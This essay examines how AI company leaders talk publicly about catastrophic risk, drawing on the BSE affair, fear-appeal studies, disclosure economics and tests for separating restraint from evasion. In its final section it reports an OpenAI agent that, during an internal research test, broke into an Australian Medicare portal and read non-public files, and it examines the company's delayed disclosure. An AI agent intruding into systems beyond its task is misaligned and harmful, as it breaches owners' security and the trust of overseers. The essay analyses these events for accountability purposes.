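The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", shows the harm that reassurance can do. Government vets identified this fatal brain disease of cattle in November 1986. At first the agriculture ministry held back information about it, partly because officials worried about exports. In February 1989 a committee of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood reported that the risk to people was "remote", but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

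That November, ministers banned cattle brains, spinal cord and some other organs from human food as a precaution, while telling people that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease and public alarm grew, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. The government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat British beef safely.

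On 20 March 1996, Britain's health secretary told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, most likely from exposure to BSE (mad cow disease). Beef sales collapsed, and the European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, since ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When people learned in 1996 that the risk was real, they felt betrayed and stopped trusting official statements about risk.

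The reassurance also affected the people responsible for keeping dangerous material out of food. According to the inquiry, the government had underplayed the 1989 ban's importance to public health and had not told the people carrying out and enforcing it that there might be a risk to humans. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was perfectly safe had little reason to make sure they removed all of the spinal cord. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of it still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

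Hindsight makes the ministers look worse than they were. If BSE had never infected anyone, few people would remember the burger. Many of the victims probably caught the disease before the 1989 ban, so franker language in 1990 would not have saved them. But it might have improved enforcement of the ban, and it would have left the government with more credibility in 1996. Ministers could truthfully have said that the risk was probably small, that scientists could be wrong, and that the ban was a precaution in case they were. The Southwood committee had already said much of this.

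The agriculture ministry was also responsible for farmers and the food trade, which gave it a reason to be optimistic apart from any worry about panic. AI companies have a much more direct interest in the products they describe. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei calling the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", which he thought an advertising campaign could not undo. If he is right, a reassuring message that later proves wrong would make the public trust AI companies even less.

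### The alarm of September 2026

AI companies had an unplanned test of blunt language when Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. He leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Axios reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

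Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million for a similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for another about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026. Axios called the reaction to Coxon's post "an online panic", but view counts measure only how often the post appeared on a screen. Lichtenberg also describes the availability cascade, a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a claim that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a large audience is not evidence that people panicked or that the warning was wrong.

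Politicians reacted quickly. According to Axios, Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a legal "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. Even Ted Cruz, who had strongly supported racing China, said guardrails were needed. Some of this language is overheated, but legislatures ordinarily respond to frightening news with briefings and bills.

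If anything, the government's response was restrained. Trump played down the warnings, and a few weeks later AI executives met at the White House and agreed to voluntary precautions, including outside audits. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, called the evidence for extinction weak and recommended "prudence more than panic", but still urged Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities.

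Polls show widespread hostility to AI, but much of it came before Coxon's post and had other causes. In March, an NBC News poll found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of people said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices. Opposition to data centres first reached a majority in February and March. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. People were therefore obstructing the industry about six months before they heard the warning, apparently more over power bills and jobs than extinction.

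The market reaction is harder to judge. When Axios reported on the alarm, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Investors don't seem to have fled, though that valuation was an expectation, not a price anyone had paid. Even a drop in AI companies' shares wouldn't prove panic, since investors may have good reasons to sell when they learn that a product is more dangerous than they thought.

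Neither Axios nor Lichtenberg describes hoarding, flight, threats or violence, but both were writing within days of the post and were mainly interested in politics. A very small number of people might respond to talk of extinction by attacking someone they blame for it, and neither opinion polls nor research on crowds would reveal that risk. Leaders have reason to avoid language that makes particular people seem like murderers, but they can still say how likely they think a catastrophe is.

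News coverage made Sam Altman sound blunter than he was. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, he said that "the world is right to be afraid". Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, makes clear that Altman meant the fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power over the economy and people's views. Altman separately named a loss-of-control accident as a major challenge. Outlook India treated the remark as being about AI risks in general. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026), Altman went on to reassure his audience that "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing".

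### Fear of a political backlash

A more immediate worry for AI leaders is that public fear might turn voters against their companies. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election, and felt lost and divided over how to offer a more uplifting message. Axios didn't name them, so nobody can match this fear to a particular leader's choice of words. The report is still better evidence of motive than any evidence about panic, because the executives apparently described the fear themselves.

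After Coxon's post, Axios wrote that the AI companies were "in full panic". Their worst case was to "lose full control of the politics", with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. Clarke and Chess might recognise this as powerful people being alarmed by how the public could react. But the companies had much more to lose from a ban than from frightened people behaving badly.

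A leader may fear a ban for unselfish reasons. Amodei has said he opposes a complete ban because it would keep people from getting the medical cures he expects from AI, and because authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway. Someone who sincerely believes this could think softer language serves the public. Yet voters who demand a ban after hearing the facts are making a political choice, possibly a bad one, and leaders can argue against it openly. When a company withholds its view of the danger to keep voters from acting on it, that is hard to call restraint.

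Companies can also have commercial motives for blunt warnings. Axios notes that such warnings can attract investors and support the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the bleak warnings "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too". In late August, Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings had worked well on engineers, investors and business customers, who took them as a sign of diligence. But it said a company that names a fear about its own product may do worse with the wider public than one that says nothing, as airlines discovered.

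The companies' audience may therefore affect their tone. Fortune reported in August that Amodei had toned down his warnings about lost jobs, and that Altman had made a similar change, as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests a connection, but neither man gave the share sale as his reason, and either may have changed his mind about jobs. Amodei became blunter about catastrophe over the same months.

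According to The Korea Times, Anthropic also conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that puts those words in a filing can't easily claim that the public would panic if its chief executive used them in an interview.

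## Does frank talk about AI danger make people give up?

Someone who believes a warning about AI might stay calm but do nothing, because she thinks nothing would help. This is fatalism, the belief that an outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. It differs from panic, because a person who panics and runs still thinks she can escape.

### Fatalism, pessimism and high estimates

Fatalism is easy to confuse with pessimism, which is only the expectation that things will go badly. A pessimist may still work hard, as a surgeon does on a patient who will probably die. Giving a high estimate of the danger doesn't make someone a fatalist either. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and he has spent much of 2026 asking for new laws.

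The difference lies in whether a person thinks the chance would change if people acted. These invented figures show four possible views:

| Person | Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Chance if people act |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 60% |
| Worried optimist | 25% | 10% |
| Gloomy fatalist | 80% | 80% |
| Cheerful fatalist | 2% | 2% |

Pessimists about AI have a good reason to act, but fatalists don't, because they think the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Some fatalists expect disaster, while others expect AI to turn out fine. A soothing speech from a chief executive could easily create more of the second kind.

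A leader who says only "25%" doesn't tell listeners how much difference they could make. Amodei had a point when he told CNN that a fixed percentage makes the future sound like a roll of the dice. A leader can solve this by giving two percentages, one for carrying on as now and one for a particular change of course.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if people develop it "unimpeded", rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Yet 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which would make little sense if they thought nobody could reduce it. This is weak evidence about the wider public, because the audience had chosen to attend and people can call something a priority without doing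 anything about it.

### Amodei's case against "doomerism"

Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. It can be both, because people who expect a catastrophe may do nothing to prevent it. If it then happens, as they expected, they were still wrong that nobody could have prevented it.

Amodei thinks the belief is false because he rejects a common argument for it, that an AI system trained to pursue many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them and will eventually take control from people. He replies that people who make this argument mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Amodei still considers loss of control a real risk, but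 objects to treating it as certain.

Many of the people Amodei calls doomers aren't fatalists. Some campaigners use the slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is a frightening claim about superintelligence but also implies that people can survive by not building it. Amodei complains that sensational voices "called for extreme actions" without enough evidence, but a fatalist wouldn't call for any action. His complaint might be a good reason to reject these people's proposals, but it doesn't show that they make others give up.

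He also blames such voices for the political backlash. He writes that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions, even though the danger was closer. Off-putting language may have contributed, but there are other possible causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points to the power of technology lobbyists and the Trump administration's attitude to the industry. Those might have produced much the same politics even if people had used milder language in 2023.

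Altman's stated reason for avoiding doomerism was accuracy, not a fear that people would give up. Suleyman's complaint about "pessimism aversion" is closer to the idea that people withdraw from bad news, but he was criticising that habit, not recommending that anyone shield the public from such news.

### How fear can lead to action or withdrawal

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) compares several psychological theories of how people respond to frightening messages. In one influential group of theories, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to her. She ignores it if it seems minor or remote, but if it seems serious, she becomes frightened and considers whether she can take the recommended action (self-efficacy) and whether that action would work (response efficacy).

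If she answers yes to both, she is likely to act. If not, she still has to cope with the fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. She may also become fatalistic, accepting that the danger is real but concluding that nothing can be done. An outsider who sees only that she has done nothing can't tell which response she had.

The same warning can therefore affect two listeners differently. A senator who hears that AI could help someone make a biological weapon can vote to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but a retired teacher can do little except write to elected officials. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that extreme threats with no clear remedy may also lead to symbolic action, rivalry or excessive deference, though it does not test this. Deference would be especially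 worrying because people who feel helpless might leave every decision to the companies that frightened them.

The theories predict that a frightening message will work better if it includes something useful to do. In the stronger version, fear alone backfires and leaves people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing frightening. In the weaker version, fear alone still helps, but less. The risk of making people give up justifies leaders in saying less only if the stronger version is true.

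### Evidence from health and climate warnings

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. In each experiment, one group saw a more frightening message than the other, and the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the more frightening messages moved people towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

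The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could act or that acting would help, and a smaller but still positive 0.21 when it didn't. This supports the weaker prediction and counts against the stronger one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

They also compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, using 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The difference was close to zero, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest effect in either direction. Perhaps a message stops becoming more persuasive once it is frightening enough.

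Most of these experiments concerned health, where people can often protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. The average effect was about the same for health (0.28) as for other subjects (0.31), which is mildly reassuring, but an individual can do far less about AI than about their own smoking. The comparison between messages with and without advice is also less reliable than the main result, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

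Climate change is a closer comparison, since nobody can stop it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some participants received a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share climate information on social media.

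Finally, participants could do tedious work to have real trees planted. They had to search a page of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information, an easy task, by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it seemed to reduce the number of trees they planted, which was harder. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, it produced something very like fatalism.

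A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that participants may have wanted to finish the survey, since the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the most time. An appeal to work together and writing a letter to a member of a future generation also seemed to reduce planting. Neither sounds likely to make people feel helpless, and the letter increased support for climate policy more than any other approach did. Some approaches still had negative effects when the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not explain everything. But before that adjustment, none of the 11 approaches increased planting, including one that emphasised how effective collective action can be.

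Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives was one of the approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting in the 63-country experiment. But a later study with a similar task, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found that this approach made people more willing to put in effort. Leaders shouldn't decide how to discuss extinction based on one result from the tree task.

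The climate experiment offers some support for Amodei's concern about a backlash. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, the gloomy message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, so a leader trying to persuade sceptics has some reason to be careful with tone. But these participants probably didn't become fatalists, since they already doubted the danger.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

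*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment on the tone of AI warnings. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but one dwelt on the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

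The frightening article increased people's estimates of the danger the most. Of its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in developing some kinds of AI, so readers who were more frightened wanted more action.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Its apparent advantage seems to have come partly from readers finding it more credible and being more convinced that regulation would work, as the theories predict. But greater fear was also associated with greater support for regulation.

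Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject in the next six months. The study did not show whether they did. Johanna also urges caution in interpreting the results because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Since there was only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles might explain the results.

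Trippenbach and colleagues are much more pessimistic about warnings of extinction, concluding that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. People preferred messages about jobs and children, while those about existential risk came last overall.

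But this method can't show that a message makes people give up, because it ranks messages against one another. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people to act. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or contact a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the low score, including that people avoid reminders of death, an idea based on terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions based on this theory and found no support for any of them. A better explanation may be that people find extinction by AI hard to connect with their own lives. Messages about jobs and children worked particularly well when they emphasised risk, so participants evidently didn't mind alarming messages about things they could picture.

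*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports this explanation. In that study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so more than statistical ones, apparently because they were more vivid. The study measured concern, not action, so some of the worried readers may also have felt helpless.

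In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people remained concerned about AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to the University of Zurich. Neuroscience News reports that the experiment had more than 10,000 participants. The result suggests that warnings of extinction don't make people fatalistic about AI in general, but the evidence is indirect, since someone can worry about biased hiring software and still think that nobody can prevent a catastrophe.

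The AI experiments give little support to the idea that one frank warning makes people give up. But leaders repeat their warnings for years, and fatalism might develop slowly as the warnings accumulate and nothing seems to change. Researchers also know little about how the choice of speaker changes people's reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues thought that frightening messages from companies might work less well than those from a respected public institution, but most studies gave too little information about the source to test this. Listeners may well ask why a speaker who is building the dangerous product doesn't stop.

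### Adding a course of action

A leader who fears causing fatalism could use a milder tone, give a lower estimate of the danger, or tell people what they can do. The evidence favours the last option. In the fear experiments, messages that assured people that they could act or that acting would help had about twice the effect of those that didn't. Softening a very frightening message to a moderately frightening one made no clear difference.

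That last result doesn't justify exaggeration either. If a very frightening message and a moderately frightening one persuade people about equally well, a leader may as well choose the more accurate one. These studies give a leader who privately thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe no reason to say "some risk" or "certain doom" instead.

*Defeatism as Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that fear-based warnings take the risks seriously, but argues that people can do so without language that discourages collective action. For example, a speaker might replace "there is nothing we can do" with a specific request and leave the description of the danger unchanged.

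Some warnings from AI leaders already include such a request. Their June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA described a frightening danger and asked Congress to require specific checks. The 2023 extinction statement said only that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which left ordinary readers who believed it with no idea what to do next. The signatories could have suggested something to do without softening the word "extinction".

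Leaders have to recommend actions they think would help. Telling people that a letter to their senator will keep them safe might raise their response efficacy, but it would be false reassurance. Some problems have no ready solution. Evan Hubinger, for example, said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A leader who agrees could say so and suggest what might allow more time to find a plan, such as slower development. Even a leader who can think of nothing that would help has a reason to speak, since someone else may have a better idea.

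A campaign to persuade the public might do well to follow the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues and talk about jobs and children instead. But if a chief executive thinks the worst danger is an engineered epidemic and talks only about jobs, the public won't learn what he believes, even if his speech is successful.

### If AI is inevitable, is the outcome?

At the start of his January essay, Amodei says that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". One could object that this encourages the fatalism he warns against. The head of a company building powerful AI is telling readers that nobody can prevent its arrival. Someone who would have supported a permanent ban might conclude that asking for one is pointless.

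Amodei could reply that people can still influence how an inevitable technology turns out. Every child who lives long enough becomes an adolescent, but parents can do a great deal to help them through it safely. If powerful AI were certain to arrive, but good decisions would reduce the chance of it causing a catastrophe from 30% to 10%, people would have a very strong reason to act. Amodei says much the same in the essay, where he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

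This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that AI's arrival is inevitable. Amodei opposes a complete ban partly because he thinks authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway. If every company and government reasons this way, each will build powerful AI because it expects the others to. The belief that AI is inevitable could then be self-fulfilling for much the same reason as the belief in doom. It could also be an accurate prediction of rivals' behavior, since a lasting ban would require them to agree and to check on one another. But voters who hear that something is inevitable probably won't try to prevent it, though they might if they heard only that preventing it is very hard.

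Even if powerful AI is certain to come eventually, people may be able to influence when. In the same essay, Amodei says it could be "considerably further out" than one or two years, and by September he was calling on companies to slow down, which would be pointless if nobody could change the pace. He could have written that powerful AI will probably arrive, but that people can affect how soon it comes and how well prepared they are. That would be just as frank about the danger and would give readers more reason to act.

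Researchers could test how calling AI's arrival "inevitable" affects people's willingness to act. They could give two groups the same warning with the same estimate of the danger, use the word in only one version, and count how many people in each group write to their representatives.

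## How to tell restraint from evasion

Research on panic and fatalism can help a leader decide whether mild language benefits the public, but outsiders can't use it to determine why a particular leader chose that language. Two chief executives may give the same careful answer, one because she fears helping an attacker and the other because he fears questions from a senator.

### Motive and effect

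A speaker who shows restraint is trying to protect other people from harm, while one who evades is trying to avoid scrutiny, cost or embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely observe the motive, but they have a better chance of working out who would have gained and who would have lost if the company had spoken.

Silence can be well meant and still do harm. Suppose a bank manager learns that the lock on a branch's back door is broken, and he tells nobody until a locksmith has fixed it, so that burglars won't hear about it. If burglars don't find out, his restraint has worked. But if they already know, his silence only stops customers from moving their jewellery somewhere safer. He has then made an honest mistake, much as British ministers did over BSE.

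Now suppose he keeps quiet because his bonus depends on a clean record. The burglars may still never find out, in which case his evasion has protected the customers by luck. They shouldn't take much comfort from that, because he will probably keep quiet again when silence hurts them. (There is also the manager who meant to tell someone and forgot. He shows neither restraint nor evasion, and large organisations are full of him.)

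People often have mixed motives for silence, and a sound reason can also be convenient. A manager is right not to tell customers the alarm code, even if the code is 1234 and he would be embarrassed if they knew. His embarrassment doesn't make the silence wrong if security alone would have justified it. But security justifies hiding the code only until he changes it, and it doesn't explain why he hasn't.

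Evasion is also different from lying. A liar says something she believes is false in order to deceive. People can also deceive with true statements, chosen to lead listeners to a false conclusion. An evasive speaker may not deceive anyone, since someone who says "I'd rather not discuss that" is openly avoiding the question.

A company might run two trials to test whether its model helps novices with dangerous biology, and find no uplift in the small trial but a lot in the large one. If the chief executive says that neither trial found any, she is lying. If she says only that "our trial with eight people found no uplift", she is telling the truth but badly misleading her listeners. If she says that the company doesn't discuss its trials, she may be showing restraint or evasion, depending on her reasons.

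Fear of helping attackers could justify her refusal to discuss the results, but not her misleading answer. If the large trial is too dangerous to describe, she can say that it exists and that she won't describe it. Silence can also mislead when people have reason to expect an announcement. If a company has promised to report every serious incident, for example, the public will take a month without reports to mean there were none.

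### What outsiders can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed why a seller who knows his product's quality may be unable to hide it. Their reasoning can also apply to safety findings. Suppose each AI company has one finding, scored from 0 (terrible) to 100 (completely reassuring), with all scores equally likely. A company can keep its score private but can't lie about it.

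If every company kept quiet, the public would assume that each had an average score of 50. Any company with a higher score would therefore publish it. The public would then realise that only companies below 50 were still silent and would lower its guess to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would then publish too, lowering the guess to 12.5. This would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had no reason to publish, so people could infer that a silent company had the lowest score.

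Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process stops early if some companies have an innocent reason for silence. In his model, a manager might have no information to release, and investors couldn't distinguish him from a manager who was hiding bad news. Suppose instead that security or the law forces a share *q* of AI companies to stay silent, whatever their scores, and the others are free to choose.

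The public judges a company that publishes by its score, and a silent company by the average score of all silent companies. A free company will therefore hide any score below that average, which we can call *t*. The silent group consists of the companies that must stay silent, whose average is 50, and the free companies with scores below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. Weighting each group by its size gives

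*t* = [50*q* + (1 − *q*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(*t*/100)]

which rearranges to (1 − *q*)*t*² + 200*qt* − 10,000*q* = 0. The positive solution is *t* = 100√*q*/(1 + √*q*). This is what happens with 1,000 companies:

| | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must stay silent | 100 | 500 |
| Score below which free companies hide | 24 | 41 |
| Free companies that hide | 216 | 207 |
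| Share of silent companies that are hiding by choice | 68% | 29% |

When few companies have a good reason for silence, most silent companies are hiding something. As good reasons become more common, a silent company is more likely to be innocent, but a company that is free to speak can also hide more, because its silence looks less suspicious. Such a company hides any score below 41, but it would have to publish a 30 if fewer companies had a good reason for silence.

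The calculation assumes that companies can't lie, that publishing doesn't hurt them, and that everyone knows a finding exists and how common the innocent reason is. These assumptions often fail for AI. Outsiders can't easily verify a published test result, and publishing one may help competitors. A company can also avoid having a bad finding by never running the test, and the public may not know that a finding exists. Nobody has a good estimate of *q* either.

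The model also assumes that companies want to look safe, but an AI company may partly want to look powerful. A frightening test result can impress investors and customers while it alarms legislators.

The model's most important assumption is that the innocent reason affects good and bad findings equally. But an AI company with a worrying finding is more likely to have a security reason for silence, because an AI model that is useless for building weapons gives its developer few dangerous results to protect. Suppose security silenced only the companies with scores below 10. A company with a score of 11 would publish so that nobody mistook it for one of them, and so would every company above it. Nobody could accuse the silent companies of evasion, but everyone would know that their findings were bad. The public can therefore be right to worry even when a company has an excellent reason for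 silence.

### Six tests

Since silence alone reveals little about motive, an outsider has to look at how a company keeps quiet and what it says instead. Six questions can help:

1. Would the missing item help an attacker?
2. Does the speaker still give a risk judgement?
3. Have qualified outsiders seen what the public can't?
4. Is there a date or condition for releasing it?
5. Do the speaker's private and public statements match?
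6. Does the company follow its own rule when doing so is costly?

To tell restraint from evasion, an outsider can ask whether the withheld information would help an attacker. The outsider has to check each item separately, because a report can contain both dangerous methods and harmless figures, and the company may cite the methods as a reason to withhold everything. The test can be unfair to a company that has another good reason for withholding something, such as protecting a victim's privacy.

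One test is whether a leader says how likely she thinks the danger is. She can do this without revealing any methods of attack, so security is a poor excuse for leaving it out. She may not know the likelihood, but even a range as wide as 2% to 40%, though awkward to give on television, is much more informative than "we take this very seriously". A precise number can also mislead, because it makes her seem candid and nobody can check whether she believes it.

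**Have outsiders seen the withheld evidence?** A company can less easily use secrecy as an excuse if it shows the evidence to people who can understand it and who are allowed to say publicly if something is wrong. It may still choose sympathetic reviewers or put some subjects off limits, as OpenAI did with the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

If a company commits to a date for publishing what it has withheld, outsiders can more easily notice if it stalls. The lack of a date doesn't prove evasion when the withheld item is a laboratory method that may never be safe to publish. Dates can also slip. If the company sets a condition for publication instead, one that outsiders can check, such as the release of a patch, is better than one that only the company can judge, such as "when we are confident".

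**Do private and public statements match?** A leader who tells colleagues that a catastrophe is likely and tells voters that it is unlikely is deceiving one of the groups. But outsiders rarely hear both versions, and people also exaggerate in private.

**Does the company follow its rule when doing so hurts it?** Any company will publish good news. If it reports the number of participants when a trial is reassuring, it can't reasonably claim that publishing the same number is dangerous when a trial is alarming. The best evidence is a company disclosing embarrassing facts that nobody else was about to reveal, as OpenAI did when it admitted that staff had let a cyber test continue after an alarm in June. Even then, a company might admit something small to win trust while hiding something larger. If a company's rule has never required it to publish something damaging, nobody knows whether it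 would follow the rule in that case.

### Private bluntness and public caution

Axios reported in July 2026 that AI leaders speak bluntly about a killer pathogen in private, but "in more careful ways" in public. The report doesn't attribute any private remark to a named leader, so readers can't use it to compare what a particular leader says in private and in public.

The difference could have innocent explanations. Axios had asked which risk worried people most, and someone might name an unlikely event because it would be so terrible. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. So a leader who says "a killer pathogen" in private and signs a letter about "a real possibility" may be expressing the same belief. People also leave out qualifications when they talk informally, and everyone who signs a joint letter has to accept its wording. A public speaker also has to consider the attention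 hazard.

The less innocent explanation is that frank public statements would bring regulation, lawsuits or lost customers. Some leaders may also want to seem sensible, as Jacob Coxon claimed. Or leaders may have been using Axios to spread a warning without having to defend it. Someone who confides in a reporter may expect the remark to appear without a name. The public then hears the warning, which is useful, but nobody can ask the speaker how likely he thinks the danger is or why he is still building the technology.

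Comparing a leader's private and public judgements of risk is a better test of whether they are being two-faced than comparing their adjectives. A leader who says "terrifying" in private and "a serious concern" in public may be describing the same estimate. If they put the risk at "one in ten" in private and call it "very unlikely" in public, they are probably giving two different estimates.

Even matching public and private statements don't prove that a leader's motives are good. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg wanted Musk to tone down his warnings about AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. Zuckerberg was just as dismissive in public, saying in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. He seems to have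 said what he believed to both audiences, but he also wanted Musk to say less so that his company would avoid scrutiny.

When private remarks aren't available, an outsider can compare what leaders said before and after they had a company to protect. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The later view is more convenient for the head of a growing business. But he may have changed his mind because of what he learned in those eight years, and the two statements don't strictly conflict, because the greatest threat to humanity could still be an unlikely one.

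### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent researched public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

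The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to show who knew what, and when:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
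| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days before sending the email. During that time, it could also have told a senior minister in person. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, went to California in early September to meet Altman and other technology leaders. Altman may not have known about the breach then.

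OpenAI first attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, similarly said that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to the people affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had not gone straight to ministers because they saw a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

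Fear of helping attackers could justify hiding the flaw from the public while the portal was still vulnerable, but not from Services Australia, which needed to know about it to protect its portal. If someone else had found the same flaw during those 29 days, the agency would have had no warning. OpenAI knew how to report a flaw privately, since it had done so with the software maker JFrog after the Hugging Face attack.

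Wanting to establish the facts is a better reason. OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs, and false alarms would have wasted the agency's time. But a short provisional warning would have been enough for the agency to start its own checks, and the agency confirmed the flaw within four days of noticing the email.

There was no release date in August either. On 18 September a ministerial staffer noted from news coverage that OpenAI now promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The 12-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have made the Medicare incident public by 28 August. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made this promise until September, so it probably didn't break a promise, but the delay was much longer than the company now considers reasonable.

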